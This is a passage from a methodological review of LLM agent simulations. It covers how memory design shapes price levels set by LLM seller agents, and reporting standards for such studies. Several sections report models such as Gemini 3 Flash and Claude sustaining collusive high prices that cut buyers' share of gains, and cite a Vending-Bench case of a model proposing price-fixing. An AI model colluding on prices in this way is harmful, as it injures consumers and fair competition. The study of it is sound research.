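The top row shows the seller modeled on Fish and colleagues' design, and the bottom row shows the full alternative. The main text gives 0.13 for the alternative because it averages over the final third of each run. With the same model, prices ranged from the joint-profit level to not far above the competitive level. The decision format made little difference. Values slightly above 1 arise partly because the designs with 21 prices are scored against slightly different benchmarks.

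In this setup, hiding the rival's price changes the memory configuration rather than the market, because both sellers choose at the same time and each learns its rival's prices only from the record of past periods.

The index ranged from 0.92 to 1.01 across the five runs of the original design, and Bichler and colleagues call an effect robust only if all five runs of the changed design fall below that range. Summarizing the history meets this standard, but hiding the rival's price does not because those runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93. Hiding the price halved the index on average, but in at least one run prices stayed as high as before.

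The effects of the two changes overlap. Hiding the rival's price lowers the index by 0.41 when the history is listed but by 0.22 when it is summarized. If the effects added up, the two changes together would bring the index to 0.12, but the actual figure is 0.31. Both changes probably remove some of the same information, although five runs per design leave the size of the overlap uncertain.

### Why a short list and a summary differ

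Shortening the history had no such effect. The five-period design also limits the seller to 21 prices, so the fair comparison is with the 100-period design under the same limit. Their indices are 1.13 and 1.09.

There are good reasons to expect this. Five periods are enough to notice a price cut and respond to it. Once prices have settled, five identical lines give about as much information as a hundred, and the sellers in both of these designs repeated the same price in each of their last 50 decisions. All the agents also kept their notes, where a rule such as "stay at 1.91" can outlast any window. Bichler and colleagues didn't test a window of zero or one and never removed the notes, so their results don't show the least memory sellers need to keep prices high.

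The summary also covers a hundred periods, but it has one row for each price the seller has tried, with the number of periods, average sales, average profit, a recent trend and, if visible, the rival's average price. It omits most of the order of events. A seller can see from a list whether its rival cut prices first or only followed the seller's own cut, but a table of averages may look the same in both cases. This loss of order is a plausible reason why summaries lower prices, but the experiment doesn't test it separately. Sorting the hundred listed periods by price instead of by date would test it.

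To find the mechanism, Bichler and colleagues searched each seller's notes for phrases about the rival's reactions, price wars, signals, undercutting and keeping prices high. They checked 66 of the matches by hand and found that 58 were correct.

| Memory | Price index | Notes with a phrase about the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Listed, rival visible | 0.97 | 98% |
| Listed, rival hidden | 0.56 | 45% |
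| Summarized, rival visible | 0.53 | 82% |
| Summarized, rival hidden, one of 21 prices | 0.34 | 6% |
| Summarized, rival hidden, probabilities | 0.24 | 3% |

With listed histories and visible rival prices, the share stays between 96% and 99% whatever the decision format. When the history is summarized and the rival's prices are hidden, the notes are mostly about the seller's own sales and profits. Bichler and colleagues conclude that what a seller sees determines whether it reasons about its rival or about which of its own prices work.

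This explanation fits the extreme designs, but it doesn't fit the ones in between well. Summarizing the history lowered prices as much as hiding the rival's price did, even though 82% of the notes still discussed the rival. Thinking less about the rival therefore can't be the only reason prices fall. Sellers can also be expected to write less about prices they can't see.

These results concern collusion in the broad sense of high prices. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, and they didn't force a seller to cut its price to see whether the other would punish it. Nearly all their evidence comes from Gemini 3 Flash. It establishes a large memory effect for that model but doesn't establish whether other models respond the same way.

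### Mixed markets

In the market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, each unit costs sellers 0.10 and buyers pay at most 0.36. Two Gemini sellers with listed histories and visible rival prices reached an average market price of 0.322 across five runs. Two Gemini sellers with summaries and hidden rival prices ended at 0.113, within the competitive range of 0.100 to 0.126, across two similar designs with ten runs each. Buyers kept 15% of the gains from trade under the first conditions and 95% under the second. These designs differ in more than memory, but the ablation suggests memory accounts for much of the gap.

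Bichler and colleagues paired sellers with different memories and found that summaries and hidden prices do not necessarily make markets competitive. In the next table, the first seller always has a listed history and sees its rival's prices, while the second has a summary.

| How the second seller sets its price | First seller's prices, to the second | Market price | Second seller's share of profit |
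|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Visible | 0.356 | 66% |
| Probabilities | Hidden | 0.260 | 71% |
| Single price | Visible | 0.279 | 86% |
| Single price | Hidden | 0.254 | 25% |

All four prices are at least twice the top of the competitive range. The first seller kept returning to a high price. The second could tell from its own sales that it could charge nearly as much, so it could benefit from its rival's price without seeing it. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest" because one seller holds the price up while another sells just below it.

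But each row is a single run of 300 periods, so the differences between rows may be due to chance. The same is true of the larger markets. Prices were competitive in three runs that combined three sellers with different memories, whether or not the sellers with summaries could see their rivals' prices. Three sellers with listed histories averaged 0.260 in another run, and four such sellers held the price at the 0.36 ceiling.

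A few runs used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. In one with reasoning switched on, a seller with a listed history competed against a seller with a summary and visible rival prices, and the first took 96% of the profit. In the matching run with Gemini, the seller with the summary took 86%. The effect of memory format may depend on the model, but one run of each isn't enough to tell.

Whether Gemini 3 Flash colludes depends on its rival as well as its memory. In the market used for the ablation, the listed-history seller had an average index of 1.11 against a copy of itself, but only 0.04 against a learning algorithm that works out what every possible price would have earned. Those averages come from three and five runs, but the gap is far too large to attribute to noise.

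### What other studies can say about particular models

| Study | History shown | Notes | Changes to competing sellers' memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues | 100 periods | Plans and insights | Notes replaced for one decision |
| Bichler and colleagues | 5 to 250 periods, listed or summarized | Plans and insights | Length and form of history, rival's prices |
| *Who Leads and Who Collects* | 20 periods | A plan and an insight, up to 40 words each | None |
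| *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* | Up to 100 periods | Previous pricing plan | One seller's access to rival prices |

*Who Leads and Who Collects*, the study that never varied memory, makes the boldest claim about models, concluding that collusion is "a property of the model". It tested the cheapest current models from four companies in markets with four sellers, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each combination of models. When all four sellers used the same model, they captured 79% of the extra profit available from a monopoly with Claude Haiku 4.5, 72% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 24% with DeepSeek's model and −15% with GPT-5 nano.

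These results compare four models under one memory condition, which is a single column of a crossed design. They are good evidence that the models differ with this prompt and this memory, because 20 runs per market is a reasonable number and the gap between the top two models and the bottom two is large. They don't show that the gap would persist if the memory were a summary or a longer table. Gemini 3 Flash, which is closely related to one of the four, moved across most of the range between monopoly and competition when only its history and its view of the rival changed.

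The opening prices support a firmer claim, because the sellers had nothing to remember yet, as with the first harvest in a simulated commons. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, in 220 cases each, and memory can't explain that difference.

GPT-5 nano's sellers charged 2.62 on average, well above the monopoly price of 2.05 in this market, and lost customers as a result, so the model's negative figure doesn't mean that it competes. The sellers' plans contained no profit calculations, only rules for staying close to rivals. Longer notes or a table of profits by price might help the model detect that its prices are too high, but nobody has tested this.

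After period 30, Claude and Gemini rarely retaliated. When a rival newly undercut them, they lowered their own price in the next period only 18% and 22% of the time, respectively, compared with about half the time in the first 30 periods. The study describes this as the models' shared refusal to retaliate once the market has settled. But from period 51 onward, the 20-period table no longer includes any of the early price cuts, and the seller usually sees 20 nearly identical lines. A 100-period table would keep the early cuts in view for much longer, and comparing the two would show whether the models retaliate less because of their own tendencies or because they can no longer see those cuts.

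The two designs also differ in when agents write their notes. Fish and colleagues' agents write their plans and insights before they name a price, so the notes can affect the current price as well as later ones. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, agents name the price first, so their notes can only affect later prices. Two studies that both report "plans and insights" may therefore give a model different opportunities to reason, which is another reason not to compare their results model by model.

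*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* makes more modest claims about models and has better evidence on memory. Its sellers use DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Two sellers instructed to be patient charged 22% above the competitive price. When one of them had less access to its rival's past prices, the markup dropped to 7%. Pairing a larger version of the model with a smaller one gave a markup of 21%. In these experiments, limiting one seller's access to past prices had a much larger effect than giving one seller a smaller model. But two sizes of the same model are more alike than models from different companies, so this doesn't show that the choice of model rarely matters.

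The study predicted the effect of limited access from a simple rule: each seller charges the high price if both did so in the previous period, and the competitive price otherwise. The rule needs only one period of memory, but each seller must see the other's price, because a seller that can't detect a price cut can't credibly threaten to punish it. The experiment fits this prediction, but prices in Bichler and colleagues' mixed markets stayed high when one seller couldn't see its rival. The conflict remains unresolved because the two studies used different models and market designs, and each mixed market was run only once.

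### When sellers can talk

In some simulations, sellers can agree on prices openly. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 blog post by Andon Labs about Claude Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, and describe an experiment in which models used the available means of communication to collude. The explicit messages make the collusion seem easy to attribute to the model. A model's proposal to fix prices is evidence of how it behaves, at least under the instructions it received, that price data alone could not provide.

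As in GovSim, however, the agreement lasts only while the agents' context or notes preserve it. Researchers could test this by letting the same sellers negotiate, then erasing the messages and any notes about them before the next price decision. If the sellers went back to competing, researchers should credit the model with proposing the cartel but attribute the cartel's persistence partly to memory.

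## What published studies report about memory, and the proposed standards

Readers can judge whether a result depends on memory only if the study describes the memory well enough for someone else to rebuild it. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) examines how often published work meets that standard. The review covered 28 simulations with language-model agents, published between 2023 and 2026. For each item in a simulation, the reviewers asked whether a programmer with only the paper and its linked materials could implement it correctly without guessing.

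### How much of a memory a reader could rebuild

An item scored 2 if the paper left the programmer nothing to guess, 1 if it named the component but left an important choice open, and 0 if it gave no usable information. A statement that agents have a memory module can score no more than 1, because it doesn't specify what enters the memory or when the software clears it. A paper that reports giving agents their "top-ranked memories" without specifying how many also leaves a choice open.

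The table shows the items most closely related to memory. Tokens are word fragments used to measure the length of a model's text. Some totals are below 28 because the item didn't apply or the coder couldn't obtain the supplementary files.

| What the programmer needs to know | Fully determined | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which past events enter the prompt, and how many | 12 of 28 | 14 | 2 |
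| How the software cuts or summarizes the history | 11 of 27 | 10 | 6 |
| The token budget, and what the software drops first | 0 of 28 | 11 | 17 |
| How each piece of data becomes text | 11 of 22 | 6 | 5 |
| The order of the parts of the prompt | 2 of 22 | 15 | 5 |

No paper fully specified its main model call, and 77% of the scores on prompt building and output parsing were below 2. These figures make the reporting of memory look somewhat worse than it is, partly because 96% of the output parsing scores were below 2, compared with 62% for prompt building. Also, no paper fully explained when the software queries the model again after an unreadable answer, so none could have counted as fully specifying its main call, however well it described its memory.

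The missing token budgets are often harmless too. The prompt in a ten-round game never comes near a model's limit, so the software drops nothing. The budget matters much more in simulations that run for days and accumulate diaries and summaries.

Three of the 28 papers have appeared in earlier sections.

| Study | Average score, whole system | Average score, main model call | Choices left open |
|---|---|---|---|
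| *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* | 1.86 | 1.73 | 10 |
| *Nicer Than Humans* | 1.89 | 1.17 | 13 |
| Piatti and colleagues (GovSim) | 1.78 | 0.93 | 20 |
| All 28 papers | 1.52 | 0.90 | 25.2 |

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* has the best-documented main call of the 28, but its researchers never shortened the record given to GPT-4. Readers can learn from good documentation which memory a team used, but not what would have happened with a different one. The documentation scores cover the whole call, so GovSim's lower score doesn't show that its memory is poorly described.

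A single coder applied a new scoring scheme, and Downes and colleagues call the 77% indicative rather than validated. Choosing between a 1 and a 2 takes judgment, and half of the history scores are 1, so a more lenient coder could have found many more than 12 adequate descriptions. It's safer to conclude that nearly every paper gives some information about the history its agents see and that many leave out a detail. The sample also includes simulations of social media, epidemics and economies, so it can't be used to estimate a rate for studies of cooperation.

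Papers that drew policy conclusions described their main call less fully (average score 0.72) than papers that explained a mechanism (1.00). Downes and colleagues didn't test this difference statistically, and the policy papers tend to use more complicated agents, which take more work to describe.

### An extension of the ODD protocol

ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details) has been a standard template for describing agent-based models since 2006. The submodels section, which states the agents' behavior as rules or equations, is the most important one for rebuilding a model. A language-model agent has no such rules, so its description has to explain how the software assembles the prompt and turns the answer into an action.

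Downes and colleagues keep the old template and add five blocks.

| Block | Subject | Items that concern memory |
|---|---|---|
| A | Cognitive architecture | Contents of working memory, long-term stores, retrieval formula and number of records, rules for writing |
| B | Identity | Whether a persona changes during the run, and by what rule |
| C | Inference configuration | A separate record for each model, including one that only supports retrieval |
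| D | Behavioral submodel | History policy, summarization, token budget, text format, order |
| E | Validation | Number of runs, ablations, tests of alternative wording |

The template has a gap in its coverage of memory. When a system calls the model in several places, researchers have to document in full only the main call, the one that produces the action, and list the others in a short inventory. But reflections, notes and summaries usually come from those other calls, and they can change how an agent acts for the rest of a run. A better rule would be to document in full every call whose output enters a later prompt. The review also scored only main calls, so it doesn't show how often papers report the prompts used to write summaries.

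### Rebuilding the naming game

Downes and colleagues also rebuilt the simulation from *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, which Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli published in 2025 with their prompts and code. In this naming game, 24 agents meet in pairs, and each picks the letter M or Q. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees its last five interactions. Over time, the whole population settles on one letter.

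The rebuilt version used Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of the original model. Downes and colleagues then changed one choice at a time and ran each variant 20 times.

| Variant | Runs that settled on M | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: table, latest interaction first | 35% | 18% to 57% |
| History in sentences | 45% | 26% to 66% |
| History in JSON, a structured data format | 30% | 15% to 52% |
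| Oldest interaction first | 45% | 26% to 66% |
| Score from the whole game, not the last five interactions | 35% | 18% to 57% |
| Different rule for pairing agents | 55% | 34% to 74% |
| Random letter at once after an unreadable answer | 35% | 18% to 57% |
| Model addressed as a player | 100% | 84% to 100% |

In the original prompt, the model is an outside observer who predicts what Player 1 will choose. The paper states this, but a programmer could easily miss it and write "you are playing" instead. That one change raised the main result from 0.35 to 1.00 and made agreement three times as fast.

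Changing the memory produced differences no larger than the noise, but the noise was large. By the usual approximation, 20 runs per variant give an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 35% only if the rate rises to at least about 78%. Detecting an increase from 35% to 65% with the same probability would take about 43 runs per variant.

A second test in the same study suggests that the wording of memory did affect individual choices. Without running a game, Downes and colleagues gave the model each invented history 300 times per variant. They compared how often it chose M after one two-round history with how often it chose Q after the mirror image. In the baseline, the model favored M by 20.0 percentage points. This fell to 6.3 points when the history was written in sentences and to 2.1 when the oldest interaction came first. When the history was in JSON, the model favored Q by 4.0 points.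 The difference between any two of these figures has a standard error of at most about 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain at least the last two changes.

These single decisions didn't predict what whole populations would do. When Downes and colleagues addressed the model as a player, it favored Q by 24.3 points in this test, yet all 20 populations settled on M. Perhaps the opening moves determined the outcome, since the model chose M 58.7% of the time when it had no history. Replaying recorded situations can't replace full runs when the claim is about a group.

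The naming game results support publishing the whole prompt, but they are weak evidence that memory is a minor detail. Every variant showed five interactions, and none removed or invented events. Earlier experiments found much larger effects from changing the number or content of the recorded rounds than from rewording them. The naming game also gives agents no reason to exploit one another. If space is short, researchers should first report which events an agent sees, who rewrites them, and the instruction that gives the agent its role. The layout of the history matters less, though one sample line takes up almost no space.

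### TRAILS and the audit card

Describing the agents' memory doesn't show whether the result depends on it. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, argue that a claim should be no stronger than the tests behind it. Using a simulation to suggest a hypothesis requires only modest checks, explaining why cooperation arises requires stronger ones, and recommending a policy requires the strongest.

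The Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations (TRAILS) lists things to test. Its eight design dimensions change the simulated system, while its five representation dimensions change only how the prompt presents that system. One design dimension covers memory length, summaries, retrieval, forgetting and how often agents reflect. One representation dimension covers the format of a given history, such as a transcript or a list.

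The boundary between design and representation isn't always clear. In the later, fuller version of TRAILS, Ye and colleagues list "last-k memory" under design but "full history vs. last three turns" under representation. Yet cutting a history to three turns removes information, as the experiments with history windows showed. A researcher who files the window under representation might wrongly expect it to make no difference.

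In the position paper, Ye and colleagues advise researchers who claim that cooperation is a stable equilibrium to test persona format and game framing before the representation of memory. That is reasonable advice about wording. They also list the memory window among the choices with small or null effects, but that ranking relied on their main results, which came from GPT-5.2. When they later compared four models, GPT-5.2 was the only one whose simulated social network didn't change significantly with a longer window.

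The Social Simulation Audit Card turns TRAILS into a procedure with five steps: state the claim, classify the possible changes, register the tests and the criterion for success, report the results, and set the claim's scope. In the second step, a change is context-relevant if it corresponds to something meaningful in human life or social theory, such as who knows whom, and context-irrelevant if it concerns only the software, such as whether a persona is a paragraph or a list.

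| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Robust | The claim holds in every tested condition, with enough conditions and runs |
| Scope-limited | The claim holds only in some context-relevant conditions |
| Implementation-sensitive | A context-irrelevant choice substantially changes the conclusion |
| Inconclusive | The tests are too few or too imprecise to tell |

When a result changes with a condition that is relevant to the context, that is a finding about the phenomenon, and the researcher should add the condition to the claim. Dependence on an irrelevant choice suggests that the result is an artifact of the software.

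Ye and colleagues tried the card on two claims about GPT-5.2. They judged the claim that its agents cooperate stably to be implementation-sensitive, because cooperation depended heavily on the format of the persona. They judged the claim that a simulated network forms echo chambers to be inconclusive, because they had measured changes in how divided the network was but had no criterion for how divided it must be to count as an echo chamber.

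### An audit of one claim of retaliation

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4 never cooperates again after its partner defects once.

1. **Claim.** After one defection by an otherwise cooperative partner, GPT-4 defects for the rest of the game because of that defection. The claim survives if GPT-4 defects at least 30 percentage points more often than in matching games where the partner never defects. The comparison is necessary because GPT-4 also exploited a partner it had no reason to punish.
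2. **Classification.** The history window is a matter of design and is context-relevant, since theories of repeated games treat the length of a player's memory as a real property of the player. The layout of the log and the names of the options are matters of representation and are irrelevant.
3. **Registered tests.** Windows of one round, three rounds and the whole game, each with the log as a table and as sentences, and 60 runs per condition.
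4. **Results so far.** Joint cooperation stayed low in nearly all of the researchers' checks, but none of those checks changed the window.
5. **Verdict.** Inconclusive, because the condition most closely tied to retaliation remains untested.

If GPT-4's extra defections stopped once the betrayal left the window, the claim would be scope-limited, meaning that GPT-4 retaliates only while it can see the defection. If the extra defections appeared when the history was presented as a table but not as sentences, the claim would be implementation-sensitive. If GPT-4 kept defecting after the betrayal had left the window, that still wouldn't prove a lasting grudge, because the window would contain GPT-4's own recent defections and it might just be continuing them.

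The verdict also depends on the classification in step 2. Ye and colleagues classified the memory window as context-irrelevant in their own audit of the echo chamber. Classifying it the same way here would change the claim from scope-limited to implementation-sensitive, even though the data stayed the same. Researchers should justify the classification before they see the results.

### PIMMUR and the review by Larooij and Törnberg

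Other proposals concern whether a simulation is a good model of human society. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) sets out six requirements: varied agent profiles, real interaction, memory, minimal control by the experimenter, agents' unawareness of what the experiment tests, and comparison with real human data. The researchers applied them to 576 studies from 350 papers and found that 91.1% failed at least one.

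Under the memory principle, agents should keep and update an internal state over time, so that they absorb information instead of rephrasing it. The scoring rule is much looser and passes any study whose agents act more than once and carry some history or state from round to round, even a verbatim log. The pass rate was 83.5% for all studies, 92.3% for those on cooperation, reciprocity and trust, and 95.5% for those on public goods and shared resources.

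Together with the review by Downes and colleagues, this suggests that most simulations give agents a memory but fewer than half fully describe what agents see in it. The comparison is only rough because the samples and methods differ. Memory windows of two and eighty rounds both pass PIMMUR, so a pass doesn't distinguish between the kinds of memory that mattered most in earlier sections.

The researchers also re-ran five published experiments with designs closer to their principles.

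| Experiment | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Agents who believed the news fell from 56.1% to 32.8% |
| Friendships in groups of three | Made agents infer relationships from conversation | Balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4% |
| Telephone game | Removed an instruction to be accurate | Messages drifted faster |
| Herd effect | Replaced a tally of others' answers with a discussion | Agents changed their answers less often |
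| Growth of a social network | Replaced friend counts with conversations | A similar spread of popularity |

These results show that instructions can produce effects that look spontaneous, though the last experiment mostly confirmed the original pattern. None of the experiments isolates the effect of memory. In the second experiment, agents had to rely on a record of earlier conversation, but the amount of information about relationships changed at the same time. A follow-up separated the effects of profiles, interaction and unawareness, but not the effect of memory.

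The principles are a poor guide for claims about models themselves. Their creators say the principles don't apply to studies that ask whether a group of machines shows some behavior without claiming that people would do the same. Most claims that a model retaliates or colludes are of this kind. A memory ablation may even need a condition with no memory, which would fail the principle on memory but is a good control.

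*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, by Larooij and Törnberg, reviews 35 papers and, according to Downes and colleagues, finds systematic gaps in validation. Ye and colleagues summarize the review's argument as a trade-off in which language models may make agents more realistic but also add uncertainty from opaque models, cultural bias, chance variation, alignment training and sensitivity to prompts. Memory isn't on that list as a separate source. The review therefore mainly bears on whether simulated agents resemble people, which a memory ablation can't settle.

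### A checklist for behavioral research

The broadest recent standard is *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026). They began with 29 possible items and asked a panel of experts to rate them in two rounds, with 68 experts in the first and 80 in the second. The final checklist contains the 14 items that more than two-thirds of the panel voted for in the second round.

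The resulting form, *GUIDE-LLM*, has one item on memory, a box marked yes, no or not applicable for persistent memory across interactions. The item is mainly meant for chatbots whose earlier sessions can influence a new one. That is worth checking, but the item doesn't cover what an agent remembers within a game. The answer would be the same for a study with a two-round memory window and one with an eighty-round window.

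Other items could reveal the difference. Researchers should report whether calls are separate or part of a running chat, describe any retrieval and agentic workflows, give their exact prompts, and say whether they have shared their code. A team could describe its agents' memory fully under these headings, but it could also complete the form without stating the history window.

| Proposal | What it requires on memory | Would it reveal a change of window from 2 to 80 rounds? |
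|---|---|---|
| *ODD+LLM* | The history policy with numbers, plus retrieval, summarization, format and token budget | Yes |
| TRAILS and the audit card | Tests of the memory choices that matter to the claim, and a list of untested ones | Yes, if the team tests or lists the window |
| *The PIMMUR Principles* | Some state that lasts from round to round | No |
| *GUIDE-LLM* | A box for persistent memory | Only through the prompts or code |

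The first two proposals work best together, since *ODD+LLM* records what a team built and TRAILS tests what depended on it. But *ODD+LLM* spreads the description of memory over several blocks, so a reader comparing two studies would have to gather the details from each block.

### A completed memory record

A one-page record can hold the whole memory configuration. This example describes an invented study in which two copies of the same model play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for 100 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

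| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Model A, version of September 1, 2026, temperature 0.7 |
| History window | The last 10 rounds |
| Selection rule | Latest rounds only, oldest first, no retrieval |
| Exact text format | "Round 39: you chose A0, the other player chose A1, you earned 0 points." Before round 1: "No rounds played yet." |
| Summary prompt | "Describe rounds 1 to [N] in at most 60 words. Report only what happened." |
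| Summary writer | Model A, working from the full log and not from its previous summary |
| Update timing | After every tenth round, the model writes a new summary of all rounds older than the window |
| Reflection | None |
| Notes | After each round, a separate call: "Write a plan for the next rounds in at most 40 words." Each plan replaces the previous one |
| Order in the prompt | Rules, summary, last 10 rounds, plan, request for an action |
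| Other traces of the past | None: no running score and no statement of the window size |
| Token limit | 800 for summary, history and plan together. The software would drop the oldest rounds first, but the longest text had 430 tokens |
| Resets | All memory is empty at the start of each run, and the provider's own memory feature is off |
| Failures | 41 of 12,000 plans ran over 40 words, and the software cut them at that point |
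| Ablations, 60 runs each | Cooperation with full memory 71%, window of 2 with the same summary 83%, no summary 74%, no plan 58%, neither summary nor plan 55%. Each figure is accurate to about 8 points either way |
| Not tested | Other models, other summary writers, other text formats |

The entry on update timing shows a gap in the agent's memory that a phrase such as "ten rounds and a summary" would hide. After round 40, the summary covers rounds 1 to 30 and the window covers rounds 31 to 40. When the agent chooses its move in round 50, the window covers rounds 40 to 49 but the summary hasn't changed, so neither covers rounds 31 to 39.

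Suppose the partner defects in round 35. The agent can see this in the log until it makes its choice in round 45. In rounds 46 to 50, the defection is no longer in the log and not yet in the summary. The new summary for round 51 may include it. Unless the plan has kept the information, the agent could seem to forgive its partner and then resume the grudge, purely because of when the software updates the log and summary.

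The team can claim that Model A cooperates 71% of the time only for the full system, because the rate falls by 13 points when the model can't carry a plan forward. That drop is slightly larger than the uncertainty of about 11 points in a difference between two conditions. Removing the summary made no detectable difference. The team hasn't separated the effect of storing a plan from that of writing one, so it should attribute the drop to the planning step as a whole.

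### Burden, code and changing models

Feuerriegel and colleagues favor a reporting checklist because, in their experience, authors often leave out even basic details such as the model version. They also took seriously the concern that researchers already fill in many forms and that more can lead to careless answers. Their experts repeatedly asked for a short checklist, and critics of earlier checklists had warned of superficial box-ticking.

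Describing an agent's memory should take little work. Downes and colleagues note that every item in their behavioral block is a choice the programmer has already made, and that their own study needed only one configuration file and a section of results. But they haven't measured how much work the template takes for other authors or shown that it helps readers rebuild simulations. A trial could test whether it helps by having programmers rebuild the same agents with and without a completed template.

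Each ablation requires new runs, so it would be unreasonable to demand a full set from every exploratory study. A team that can't run them all can still publish the record, list what it didn't test, and make its claim about the particular combination of model and memory. But a team that wants to make a claim about the model alone should run at least the ablation most likely to overturn that claim, which for retaliation usually means changing the history window.

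Papers still need a written description when their code is public, even though the code is a more reliable record of what the software was written to do. Downes and colleagues took linked materials into account in their scores, and many items still fell short. They found it easy to miss an instruction in the naming game, although its code and prompts were public. Code can also depend on outside software that changes. Of 17 papers that relied on an outside framework, none fully specified the framework, its version and what it was used for.

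Code doesn't show which settings a particular run used. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, some results at a window of three rounds look as if they came from the wrong prompt, and the logged prompts could show whether they did. Researchers should therefore publish their code along with the complete prompts from a few points in a run, such as the first, middle and last rounds. Readers could check these in minutes without running anything.

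The last objection is that companies keep changing or withdrawing the models they host, so nobody can repeat an experiment exactly, no matter how well researchers describe the memory. This is largely true. Feuerriegel and colleagues note that companies don't have to disclose such changes, and that even setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. None of the 28 papers that Downes and colleagues reviewed gave the identifier that some companies supply to show exactly which system produced an answer, and some hosting services don't offer one.

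But a record of the memory settings is more useful when models change. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends that independent teams run the same specification on other model families and later versions. Such a comparison shows how the models differ only if the memory stays the same. In Fish and colleagues' rerun with GPT-5.2, the memory may have changed along with the model. Even when a company replaces its model, a research team can keep its own memory software fixed and publish the settings.
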